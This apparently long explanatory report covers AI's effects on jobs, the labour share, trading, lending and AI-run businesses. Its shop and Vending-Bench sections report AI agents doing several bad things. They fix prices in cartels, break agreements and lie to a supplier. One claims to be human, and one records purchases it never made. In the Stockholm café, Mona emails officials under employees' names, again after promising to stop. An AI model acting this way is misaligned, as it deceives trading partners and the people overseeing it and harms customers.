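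Results also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. On GDPval, AI systems matched or beat professionals nearly half the time in 2025 (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*). In another test that year, the best agent completed 2.5% of the freelance projects. The two tests give very different estimates of the share of office work AI can do, and neither used a representative sample of the work people do.

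### What people use AI for

A system that fails at five projects out of six can still be useful for parts of all six. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys from 2024 and 2025 in which nearly 50% of US workers used AI. That share is much higher than one would expect from any test of finished projects, but workers who use AI are not necessarily being replaced by it. The surveys count a worker who asks a chatbot to check a spreadsheet as a user, along with one whose employer has stopped hiring assistants because the chatbot does their work.

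The Anthropic Economic Index tries to separate these cases. It matches requests to Anthropic's model Claude with the tasks that make up each occupation, and classes them as either automating a task or helping a person do it. Asking Claude to write an entire report, for example, counts as automation, while asking for comments on a draft counts as help. The index covers only one company's users. Its March 2025 edition, on which Brynjolfsson and colleagues base their main results, also leaves out businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software. A business that wanted to automate a task on a large scale would probably do it that way. Later editions include these businesses.

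### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that people are losing work to AI concerns the youngest workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from ADP, which handles payroll for firms with over 26 million American employees. They follow a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. They sort occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work a language model could in principle do or speed up, using earlier ratings produced with GPT-4. The groups therefore don't reflect whether a particular employer uses AI.

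The table shows how employment changed between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026.

| Workers | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Aged 35 to 40, all occupations | +11% |
| Aged 22 to 25, all occupations | −2% |
| Aged 22 to 25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Aged 22 to 25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |

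Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no widespread displacement, since employment has grown even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Their headline figure is a 19% gap among workers aged 22 to 25. Employment of these workers in exposed jobs has fallen to 89% of its 2022 level, while in other jobs it has risen to 110%. Their employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in other jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

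The 19% measures how far young people's employment in exposed jobs fell relative to their employment in less exposed jobs, not the share who lost their jobs. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, and anyone who moves between the two groups counts twice. If each group starts with 100 young people and ten would-be programmers become electricians instead, the groups change to 90 and 110, which gives a gap of 18% although nobody is out of work. Switching can't be the whole explanation, because young people's total employment at these firms fell by 2% while employment in every older group grew. That 2% is a better guide than the 19% to how much work young people as a whole have lost.

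The gap has also widened more slowly than the headlines suggest. Earlier versions of the paper reported a gap of 13% and then 16%, but they used a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm. By the simpler measure Brynjolfsson and colleagues now use, the gap was already 15% in July 2025.

Firms have mostly cut hiring rather than laid off existing staff, and national figures look similar. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that American employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million people in September 2026, little changed from the month before, while 3.4 million quit. REBusinessOnline reports that the economy lost 6,000 jobs in November, but unemployment was only 4%. Slower hiring does little harm to people who already have jobs, but it can be serious for new college graduates. It may also hurt firms later by leaving them with fewer experienced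 workers.

Base pay has barely responded so far. According to standard theory, and the wage ceiling in particular, pay should fall for work that machines can also do. Employers may find it easier to leave a post empty than to offer less for it, or the change may have come in bonuses and shares, which the pay figures exclude.

### Whether AI caused the gap

Brookings describes several studies that combine measures of AI exposure with employment records. These studies can all show a correlation between exposure and employment, but the exposed occupations also share other traits. They tend to be office jobs done on computers, often by people who went to college, and anything else that hurts such jobs could produce the same correlation.

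Critics of the original 2025 paper immediately offered other explanations, and economists at Google blamed interest rates, Fortune (2026) reports. Companies that expanded while borrowing was cheap would cut back once it became expensive, most easily by no longer hiring juniors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap persists when they control for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and that it kept widening through mid-2026, long after rates had peaked.

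Remote work is a harder alternative explanation to rule out, because work that people can do from home is mostly done on a computer and so overlaps heavily with work exposed to AI. If newcomers are harder to train at a distance, firms with remote staff might prefer experienced people whether or not they use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with data on remote work by occupation from Lambert and Schindler (2026), and the gap remained. That is evidence against remote work as the only cause, but weaker evidence against it as a partial cause. To separate the two effects, a statistical control needs occupations that are highly exposed to AI but impossible to do remotely, or the reverse, and there are relatively few of these.

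The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar levels of education. The job market for graduates may have worsened for reasons other than AI. AI may also be good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of the effect they want to measure. The payroll data can't show which explanation is right.

SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, says that other researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young workers exposed to AI in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November that year, so AI can hardly explain a decline that started earlier. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. They add that by November 2022 the exposed occupations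 were back at roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to the others, and that they have since fallen below it.

Their strongest evidence that AI caused the decline is that it appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where people use AI mostly as an aid, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. Higher interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce that difference. Young workers have also lost ground in occupations that rely on written, standardised knowledge, while experienced workers have gained in those that rely on knowledge learned through practice.

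The ADP firms, however, are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, attribute the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. They also acknowledge that their estimates have become more sensitive to technical choices when they account for overall changes in each firm's hiring. AI has plausibly reduced entry-level hiring in some office occupations, but these data do not show by how much.

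### The labour share

Employment figures don't show when workers keep their jobs but receive less of what their firms earn. The labour share would fall in that case, and it has fallen to 53.0% of US nonfarm business output. The Tribune reports that this third-quarter figure is the lowest ever, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics first put the second quarter of 2026 at 52.8%. The report can be true only if the Bureau has since raised its second-quarter figure.

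Much of the decline came before generative AI. The labor share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to a speech by the Federal Reserve official Barr reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). It has averaged about 55.6% since 2020, according to *حصة العاملين الأمريكيين من الدخل تهبط إلى أدنى مستوى منذ 1947* (2026), a report in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. The share was 63.9% in early 2000 and has since fallen about 11 points. This decade's average is about 8 points below the 2000 figure, but it includes the years after ChatGPT's release, so it is only a rough guide to how much of the fall came earlier. Another measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, has been falling since the 1970s.

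But the decline has recently become faster. Hindustan Times reports that 2026 may be the first year since 1929 in which American workers receive less than half of domestic income. The Bureau's September figures, some of which it has since revised, help to explain this. Over the year to the second quarter of 2026, hours worked in the business sector rose by 0.4% and hourly pay by 3.5%, so total pay grew by 3.9%. Output grew by 2.5% and prices by 4.7%, so the value of output grew by 7.3%. Pay therefore fell by about 3% relative to the value of output, which lowered the labour share by a little under two percentage points even though people worked slightly more hours.

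Much of the difference went to profits. US corporate profits before tax rose by 23.4% in the year to the third quarter and reached a record 13.2% of domestic income, compared with an average of 9% in the year before the pandemic. AI may have contributed, because large profits from selling AI chips reduce the labour share even if the chips never do a task that a person used to do. Jason Draho of the bank UBS cites the chip maker Nvidia as a hugely profitable technology company whose margins competition might reduce.

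The official measure could also miss some of the harm to workers. The Bureau assumes that self-employed people earn as much per hour as employees in the same sector, because it can't observe how much of their income is pay for work. If AI halved what a freelance illustrator could charge per hour, the labour share would not directly reflect her loss. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelancers' work.

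If machines were rapidly taking over work across the economy, output per hour of human work should be rising unusually fast. It grew by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026 and has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019. The rate since 2019 is faster than the 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, but almost exactly the average since 1947.

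## How algorithms take over trading, lending and company decisions

Software can take over capital allocation more easily than most office work. Prices, balances and repayments are already numbers, and a bad decision soon shows up as a loss. Exchanges and banks therefore automated many decisions long before anyone tested AI agents on freelance projects. "Algorithms run the markets" can mean that programs send out fund managers' orders or that they decide what funds should own, which gives them much more influence.

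### Three levels of delegation

An investor can delegate execution, selection or the mandate to software. Software that handles execution carries out trades that a person has chosen, and decides only when and where to place the orders. Software that handles selection chooses the assets within a mandate that a person has set. The mandate covers the aim of the investment, the risks it may take and the assets it may hold. If software also sets the mandate, no person decides what the money is for.

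Suppose Maria pays $500 a month into a workplace pension. A committee at her employer set the default split, 80% in a share fund and 20% in bonds, and Maria never changed it. The share fund follows an index, a published list of companies weighted by their market value, so $20 of her $400 goes into a company that makes up 5% of the index. Nobody at the fund asks whether the company is a good investment. If 100,000 members pay in the same amount, the fund has to buy $2 million of that company's shares, and an execution algorithm might split the purchase into 2,000 orders of $1,000 to avoid pushing up the price.

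A formula selects the shares here and software buys them, but people still set the mandate. Maria decided to stay in the plan, the committee chose the split and the index, and staff at the index company wrote the rules for which firms belong on the list. An automated adviser would take over part of that mandate by using Maria's answers about her age, her income and how she would feel about losing 20% to set the split between shares and bonds. Its designers would still choose the formula, and Maria would still state the goal. Software would control the whole mandate only if it also chose the goal and nobody could overrule it.

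### What trading shares measure

Official estimates of algorithmic trading measure different things, and many of the most cited are years old. In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission estimated that at least half of the volume in US shares came from high-frequency trading, in which firms' computers buy and sell on the firms' own account within fractions of a second. The European Securities and Markets Authority examined trading in 100 European shares in May 2013. It attributed 24% of the value traded to high-frequency traders when it counted only companies whose main business was high-frequency trading, and 43% when it counted everyone whose orders were fast enough.

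American regulators found that high-frequency firms, which trade for themselves, did more than half of the trading in US government bonds on the electronic markets between dealers in October 2014. For currencies, a committee of central bankers at the Bank for International Settlements estimated in 2020 that execution algorithms handled 10% to 20% of spot trading, the immediate exchange of one currency for another. Those algorithms carry out other people's orders, so the two figures measure different kinds of automation and don't show that currency markets are less automated than bond markets.

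Many trading programs follow fixed rules and involve no AI in the modern sense. *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile* (Abbas, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the share of AI content in patent applications on algorithmic trading rose from 19% in 2017 to over 50% in every year since 2020. Firms patent some methods they never use, so this is evidence of interest in AI but doesn't measure how much trading AI does.

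Even a perfect figure for trading volume would be a poor guide to who makes investment decisions. Suppose a pension fund sells $100 of shares to a high-frequency firm, which resells them a second later to another such firm, which sells them to an insurance company. The exchange records $300 of trading. High-frequency firms took part in all three trades and were on four of the six sides, so their share is 100% counted by trades or 67% counted by sides. The only lasting change is that the shares moved from the pension fund to the insurer, and a person may have made both the decision to sell and the decision to buy.

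Index funds, by contrast, trade little but own a great deal. By the end of 2024 they held about half of the money in long-term US mutual funds and exchange-traded funds. Mosk and Singh (2025), in *Advances in Artificial Intelligence*, measure the size of automated advisers by comparing the assets they manage with the value of the US stock market. Adding those assets to the index-fund total would count some dollars twice, because automated advisers put much of their clients' money into index funds.

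Funds that use AI to pick investments trade more than other funds, according to investingLive's *AI adoption in trading applications is accelerating*, which summarises a 2024 report by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Their share of trading therefore overstates how much of the market they own. An index fund has also automated selection almost completely, but with a rule simple enough for a clerk to follow. It buys what other investors already value highly, so it relies on those investors, human or machine, to judge what companies are worth.

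### Automated lending

Automated lending affects what an economy builds more directly than automated share trading does. A new loan can pay for a house, machine or factory that would not otherwise exist, while most share trading moves existing shares between owners.

A lender can automate loan approvals because each one depends on comparing the applicant's probability of default with the probability at which the loan breaks even. Suppose a bank lends $10,000 for a year at 12% interest and pays 4% for the money. If the borrower repays, the bank earns $800. If she defaults and the bank recovers 40% of the loan, it loses $6,400, including its own interest costs. The loan breaks even when the probability of default is 800 / 7,200, or about 11%. A program would therefore approve an applicant whose probability it estimates at 9% and reject one at 13%. If the managers raise the interest rate to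 15%, the break-even probability rises to nearly 15% and the second applicant gets her loan. The software selects the borrowers, but the managers still set the rate, and one change to it can alter thousands of approvals.

In some markets, software already makes nearly all of these decisions. Upstart, an American platform that mostly arranges personal loans, reported that about nine in ten of its loans in 2024 went through without its staff stepping in. Small loans to many similar borrowers suit this method because a lender can learn from millions of past repayments. A loan for a new steelworks has few precedents, so Upstart's figure can't be generalized to all lending.

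When a bank employee still signs off on each loan, it can be unclear whether the employee or the software decides. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, that calculating a person's credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. A signature is therefore weak evidence that a person decided. Better evidence would be how often employees overrule the software and whether they have information that it lacks.

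### When trading algorithms meet one another

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, in what traders call a flash crash. Investors were already nervous that afternoon when a mutual fund company decided to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in prices. US regulators later found that the company's selling algorithm was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency trading firms bought many of the contracts and began trading them back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster.

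During one stretch of 14 seconds, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The fund company finished selling in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size had taken it more than five hours. A five-second automatic pause in futures trading stopped the fall in prices. A person had decided to sell, and the software only carried out the sale, which is the lowest level of delegation. The damage came from a badly chosen rule for how fast to sell and from the way other programs reacted to the selling.

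Algorithms that learn can also settle into a pattern that nobody programmed. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes simulations by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji in which several trading algorithms have better information than the rest of the market about an asset's value. They learn by trial and error how much of the asset to trade. The more they buy, the more the price rises, which reduces all of their profits.

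For example, suppose an asset is worth $12 more than its price, and each unit that two informed traders buy raises the price for both by $1. If each buys three units, each earns $18. If one buys four and the other three, the larger buyer earns $20 and the smaller $15. If both buy four, each earns $16. Each trader earns more by buying four than three, whichever amount the other buys, so competition should lead both to buy four. They would each earn more if they agreed to buy three, as a cartel would.

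In the simulations, the algorithms reach something like the cartel outcome without any agreement. One cause is a learning error. An algorithm tries a large trade just as other people's random orders move the price against it, and it loses heavily. It then avoids large trades and never learns that they are usually profitable. If this happens to all the algorithms, they all trade cautiously and share the higher profit. Dou, Goldstein and Ji also found a mechanism closer to an ordinary cartel, in which the algorithms learn to trade aggressively for a while whenever the price suggests that one of them has bought too much.

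Better AI might end the collusion that comes from the learning error, because a smarter learner would discover that the first trader to buy four units earns $20. Collusion that rests on punishment could survive, because a smarter learner would foresee the punishment. Under both kinds of collusion, whoever trades with the algorithms loses money, which may include Maria's pension fund, and prices reflect less of what the informed traders know.

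Hadfield and Koh point to real-world evidence of algorithmic collusion in petrol retailing, where German stations began using pricing software in 2017. They cite only simulations for collusion in trading. Regulators would find collusion in either market hard to prosecute, because competition law usually requires an agreement and these programs never exchange messages. Digital Watch's *IMF calls for stronger AI regulation in global securities markets* lists collusion among the risks the IMF sees in AI trading, along with model concentration, where many firms rely on the same few models. Funds that use the same model might all sell at the same time, even if each had set its mandate independently.

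Language models have also traded real money, with poor results so far. In autumn 2025, the research firm Nof1 gave six of them $10,000 each and let them choose their own trades in cryptocurrency derivatives for about two and a half weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek's model about 5%. The other four, from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI, lost between 31% and 63%, and the six together lost about 28%. The ranking is almost no evidence of which model trades best, because each model had only one account, the period was short, and borrowed money magnified each bet.

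### An AI shopkeeper

Running a company is a broader task than choosing assets, because it also means finding suppliers, setting prices, managing people and dealing with customers who lie. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents, began having an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's office. The agent in this experiment, Project Vend, was a version of Anthropic's model Claude named Claudius. According to the instructions quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, Claudius was to make a profit by stocking popular products, which it could choose itself, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

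Claudius found obscure products quickly, but it lost money, let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. The first report, Anthropic's *Project Vend*, concluded that the company "would not hire Claudius". Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes much better results in the second phase, when newer models ran machines in San Francisco, New York and London and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

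The most useful changes were ordinary. Claudius could always see what it had paid for an item, and its instructions required it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Prices went up and promised delivery times got longer, but both became realistic. Anthropic compares these checks to bureaucracy, where checklists keep employees from repeating old mistakes.

Adding a second AI, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to stop Claudius from being too generous helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which also cost the shop money. Cash turned down over a hundred requests for lenient treatment but approved about eight times as many. In one message, its figures for the revenue target, the sales so far and the remaining gap were off by about $64. Anthropic thinks the business may have made money in spite of its chief executive, and notes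 that both agents ran on the same underlying model and so had the same blind spots. A firm would need to consider these shared blind spots before replacing its human managers with an AI that supervises another AI.

People also caught mistakes that neither agent noticed. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price set now, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Claudius also had no access to a payment interface, so a human had to approve every purchase. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) says that when Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the agent, they manipulated it into giving away its entire stock.

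Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson says in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) that after six months the machine was doing so well that it became boring. He doubts that humans could do much better, but he has an interest in saying so, and his company's own simulation suggests otherwise.

### Vending-Bench and its cartels

That simulation is Vending-Bench, and Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes its current version. An agent starts a vending business and runs it for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Deliveries can arrive late or not at all, and customers ask for refunds. The score is the average money left at the end of the year over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, and Epoch AI says that even the top models earn only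 a small fraction of this. The $63,000 is a calculation, and no person has shown they could earn it under the same conditions.

Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, in which several agents sell to the same customers and can email one another. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported on a contest between Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Reece (2026) quotes an account in which all three were buying drinks for $1.50 and Sol began by proposing that nobody sell below $2.15. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, which reduced its margin from 65 cents to 64 and gave it a chance to take all of its rivals' customers.

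Unlike the algorithms in the trading simulations, these models made explicit agreements, which competition law clearly forbids, and left a written record of them. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs counted 11 agreements broken by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3. Opus 5 waited a week before telling Kimi K3 that it had abandoned one of their deals. Without being asked, it also set up a wholesale business and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. It finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. This is not comparable with the $63,000, because the agents had to share their customers.

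Other models suggest a similar link between ruthlessness and profit. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 colluded less than its predecessors but also earned less, and that the company found no deception or power-seeking in its runs. Fable 5, a later model, returned to the old behaviour, lying to a supplier about a competing offer and forming price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another simulation, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. If real markets worked this way, owners who cared only about profit would tend to choose the less honest manager. But a handful of models is not enough to establish the pattern, and the simulation leaves out much of what makes dishonesty expensive, including regulators, courts and customers who remember being cheated.

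It is also unclear whether the models would do the same with real money. Five days before Andon Labs published the contest, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 showed the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. The two companies ran different tests, so both results could be right. A model that recognises a simulation might treat it as a game in which deception is acceptable, as it is in poker. Petersson replies that nobody has established that models can reliably tell a simulation from a real business.

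### A shop and a café

In 2026, Andon Labs moved on to physical businesses. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes how the company's founders signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a credit card. Luna, which runs on a Claude model, chose the stock, found painters and instructed them by phone, interviewed job applicants, and set prices and shifts. In Stockholm, an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, opened a café and hired two baristas.

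Both businesses have lost money. By September, Luna had $60,000 left and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to an SFGate article quoted by Slashdot. Luna had calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. The café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many of those days the AI costs at least as much as the café takes in, according to Tuutti (2026) in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

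Some of this is clearly the agents' fault. Luna ordered too many kinds of scented candle, and SFGate's reporter found nothing useful for sale. But nobody ran the same shop with a human manager for comparison, and many new shops and cafés fail anyway. The experiment also creates problems that an ordinary business would avoid. The reporter had to order a soda from Luna through a telephone receiver, even though the clerk, Felix, was standing at the counter, and Luna thought the reporter wanted a lollipop.

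People keep a good deal of authority in the businesses, which Petersson says run without a single human decision-maker. His claim is true of much of the daily selection, but Andon Labs legally employs the shop's workers, guarantees their pay and handles personnel matters. The SFGate reporter wrote that people still had to approve every decision Luna made. Felix told *IEEE Spectrum* that he almost felt as though he were running the shop himself, with an AI that kept a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions to check something in the back room because he doesn't want to leave customers unattended.

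In the shop, the agent chooses the goods and people carry out its decisions, because it can't do physical work. This is the reverse of the stock market, where machines first took over executing trades while people still chose the investments. The shop's arrangement would reduce spending on managers' wages sooner than on clerks' wages.

The only dismissal Luna has made so far shows how much it still depends on people. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but had forgotten it, and somebody had to remind it before it acted. Whoever reminds an AI manager of the rules has a large influence on its decisions, even if the machine makes them.

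tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI* describes a different obstacle for Mona. Swedish businesses often need BankID, a digital identity that only a person can hold, so people had to register the business and file its tax returns. This rule, meant to keep a person responsible, did not stop Mona from making decisions, but it made some of them worse. Mona preferred suppliers that didn't ask for BankID, and it signed a three-year electricity contract without comparing prices because the supplier didn't require it. Mona also emailed officials about an alcohol licence under the names of Andon Labs' employees, promised to stop after a warning, and soon did it again with another colleague's name.

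Petersson expects AI to be able to run a company like Walmart in about two years and health care in about five. The performance of his own company's agents makes this look optimistic. When about 25 *Fortune* journalists gave one agent orders for a conference, it lost track of several, recorded purchases it had not made and then bought everything in a rush the night before. He concedes that agents do well with one task but badly with a hundred in parallel, and a large retailer has far more than a hundred. Agents may soon get better at this, since Claudius improved a great deal in six months. So far, though, most of the evidence that AI can run a business profitably comes from a vending machine in an AI company's office.

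### Decisions about investment

In capital budgeting, a company decides whether to make long-term investments, such as buying a fridge, opening another shop or building a factory. These decisions shape the economy for years. Software can do the arithmetic easily. Suppose a machine costs $100,000 and should bring in $30,000 a year for four years. At an interest rate of 8%, those earnings are worth about $99,400 today, so the company should not buy it. If the forecast is $31,000 a year, they are worth about $102,700 and it should. A difference of $1,000 a year in the forecast reverses the decision, so whoever supplies the forecast and chooses the interest rate effectively makes the decision.

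In Andon Labs' experiments, people made the largest of these decisions. The founders signed the lease for the San Francisco shop, which costs $7,500 a month, or $270,000 over three years. That is 2.7 times the budget they gave Luna. Luna could choose what to stock but not whether to open the shop. The founders say they want to learn what AI can do, not to make retail profits. They and their investors, who include the startup programme Y Combinator, are paying for information, so the shop can stay open while losing money, whereas an owner who needed the income might well have closed it.

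Other people may soon try the same thing with different aims. In September 2026, Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, a platform that gives agents the email, phone and banking access they need to run a company. Luna has already applied for a loan. If a bank's software assessed such an application, algorithms would decide on both sides, much as in Alexander's picture of algorithm-run banks lending to algorithm-run companies. But a bank needs a borrower it can take to court, which for now means a person or a company. In Luna's case, that borrower is Andon Labs.

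## Whether companies and funds could have no human owners

If Luna's shop fails to repay a loan, the bank can pursue Andon Labs, which is owned by its founders and investors. Alexander argued on Slate Star Codex that every company should ultimately have human owners. The first company needed human investors. If it bought a second company, and the second bought a third, the people who owned the first would indirectly own all three. He called humans the "stockholders of last resort", though he ended the argument with "(is this right?)".

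The human owner of last resort is the person at the end of such a chain of companies and funds. Alexander's argument shows that every chain starts with a person, but it may not end with one, because owners can give up property without passing it to anybody else. In his own example, a wealthy philanthropist sets up a charity that runs on software and supports mathematical research. Lawyers have for centuries created arrangements in which property has no owner, though always with people in charge.

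### Property that nobody owns

A shareholder can usually vote on how the company is run, sell the shares and receive part of the profit. The arrangements below split these rights up or remove some of them.

| Arrangement | Who votes | Who can sell | Who receives the profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | Shareholders | Shareholders | Shareholders |
| University endowment | Trustees | Trustees, but the proceeds stay in the fund | The university |
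| Foundation-owned firm | The foundation's board or a separate trust company | The board, if the charter allows it | The foundation's causes |
| Purpose trust | Trustees | Trustees, if the purpose allows it | Whatever the founder specified |
| Two companies that own each other completely | Each company's managers | Each company's managers | The companies themselves |

A donor who gives $10 million to a university endowment can't take it back, and the trustees can't keep it. Students benefit from the money but have no shares to sell. The German engineering company Bosch divides the rights of ownership further. A charitable foundation owns about 94% of Bosch's capital and spends the dividends on causes such as health and education, while a separate trust company has about 93% of the votes and practically no claim to the profits.

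A purpose trust serves a goal instead of named people. In 2022 the founder of the clothing company Patagonia and his family gave all of its voting shares, 2% of the total, to such a trust. They gave the other 98% to a non-profit organisation that spends the dividends on environmental causes. English courts traditionally refused to uphold most private purpose trusts, because nobody could sue a trustee who ignored the purpose. Places that now allow them usually require the founder to name an enforcer.

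Some large firms already have no ultimate human owner, so Alexander's claim is false if taken literally. But people still cast all the votes in these firms, and most of the money ends up serving people.

Companies that own shares in each other eliminate people's claim on their assets only if the cross-ownership reaches 100%. Suppose companies A and B each have factories worth $100 million, each owns 60% of the other, and people own the remaining 40% of both. Each company is worth its own factories plus 60% of the other company, which comes to $250 million (100 + 0.6 × 250). People's 40% of each company is worth $100 million, so their shares total $200 million, the value of all the factories. If the companies owned 99% of each other, each would be worth $10 billion on paper, and people's 1% of each would still be worth $100 million.

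Shareholders can lose control much sooner. If A and B each own 60% of the other, their managers can vote those shares to keep each other in office against the wishes of every human shareholder, and never pay a dividend. Company law often prevents this. In Delaware, for example, if A owns a majority of B's voting stock, B can't vote its shares in A.

### A company with no members

A limited liability company, or LLC, is an American type of business whose owners, called members, can write almost any rules into its operating agreement. The law professor Shawn Bayern proposed using this freedom to create a company with no members in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). He connected the idea with Bitcoin, a digital currency that software can hold and spend without a bank.

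Suppose Priya writes a program that rents out online storage. She forms an LLC with herself as the only member, and its operating agreement commits the company to do whatever the program decides. She transfers the program and $50,000 to the company, then resigns. If this legal arrangement works, the LLC is still a legal person that can own property and sign contracts. It has no members who could vote or sell their stakes, and the profit stays in the company. Bayern (2016) calls such entities "memberless", because only an agreement or an algorithm determines what they do. *In the Company of Robots* (Bayern, 2021) points out that the software doesn't have to be intelligent. Better AI would therefore make these companies more profitable without affecting whether the law allows them.

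Many LLC statutes dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern thinks an operating agreement can override such rules, but at least one critic who reviewed the statutes and case law concluded that it cannot. That critic still agreed that software could effectively control an LLC. Bayern also designed a version that avoids the problem by using two LLCs. Priya forms both with the same operating agreement, makes each a member of the other and resigns from both. Each company then has a member, but no person owns either.

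Others expect courts to stop this somehow, whatever the statutes allow. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) replies to several versions of this objection, including that the result is too far outside legal experience and that judges will fear robots taking over the world. In a post for Oxford Law Blogs (2019), he argues that banning companies with no members would achieve little, because everybody accepts LLCs with one member. Priya could stay on as that member and promise by contract never to change the operating agreement.

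This is a good argument about control but a weaker one about ownership. If Priya remains a member, the company still has a human owner, even if she never interferes with it. She may have a claim to the profits, which her creditors can pursue and her children can inherit.

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2021), LoPucki accepts that Bayern has shown how anyone can give an algorithm legal personhood, but discusses this alongside warnings that AI threatens the human race. A ban might be hard to enforce. In *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (Cambridge University Press, 2021), Bayern says founders can choose among many jurisdictions and many ways to set up such a company. AI and law scholars writing in Technical.ly also think some US states allow an LLC with no human owner. They suggest teaching AI systems to obey the law.

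Courts have barely tested any of this. Motive may be a bigger obstacle than law, because Priya gives up everything she puts into the company. She might do that for a cause or to escape liability, but ordinary investors have no reason to buy into a company that can never pay them. Ownerless companies would therefore have to start with gifts, and could then grow by borrowing or reinvesting their earnings.

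### Delaware's proposal

In mid-2026, officials in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, proposed a new kind of business called an Artificial Intelligence Company. According to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), an AI agent would manage the company without directors or employees, and the company could own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. The state legislature may consider the bill when it returns in January 2027.

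Unlike Bayern's company, this one would need a member, either a person or another company. According to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, the member would supply the capital but would be liable for the company's debts only if it failed to keep the company adequately funded or used it to break the law or commit fraud. The proposal removes the human manager but leaves an owner. If that owner is another company, any human owner would be further up the chain of ownership.

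Most of the criticism is about liability. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* reports that James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor that the proposal could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. Jenkins (2026) reports in *Alternative Entities* that the legal scholar Ann Lipton questions whether the proposal would protect owners at all. Critics cited by Fasken add that fear of prison, dismissal or disgrace restrains human managers but not software.

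Supporters reply that AI-run commerce is coming anyway and will move offshore if no US state regulates it. They propose a 30-month trial in which each company would have to log its activities and tell prospective business partners that it is an autonomous entity. The trial would exclude banking, so Alexander's algorithm-run banks would need some other legal form.

Delaware also earns over $2 billion a year from company fees and taxes, about a third of the state's revenue, and Texas and Nevada are competing for that business. A state in this position might allow a new type of company to protect that income, even if few businesses need it, which supports Bayern's doubts about a ban.

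### Decentralised autonomous organisations

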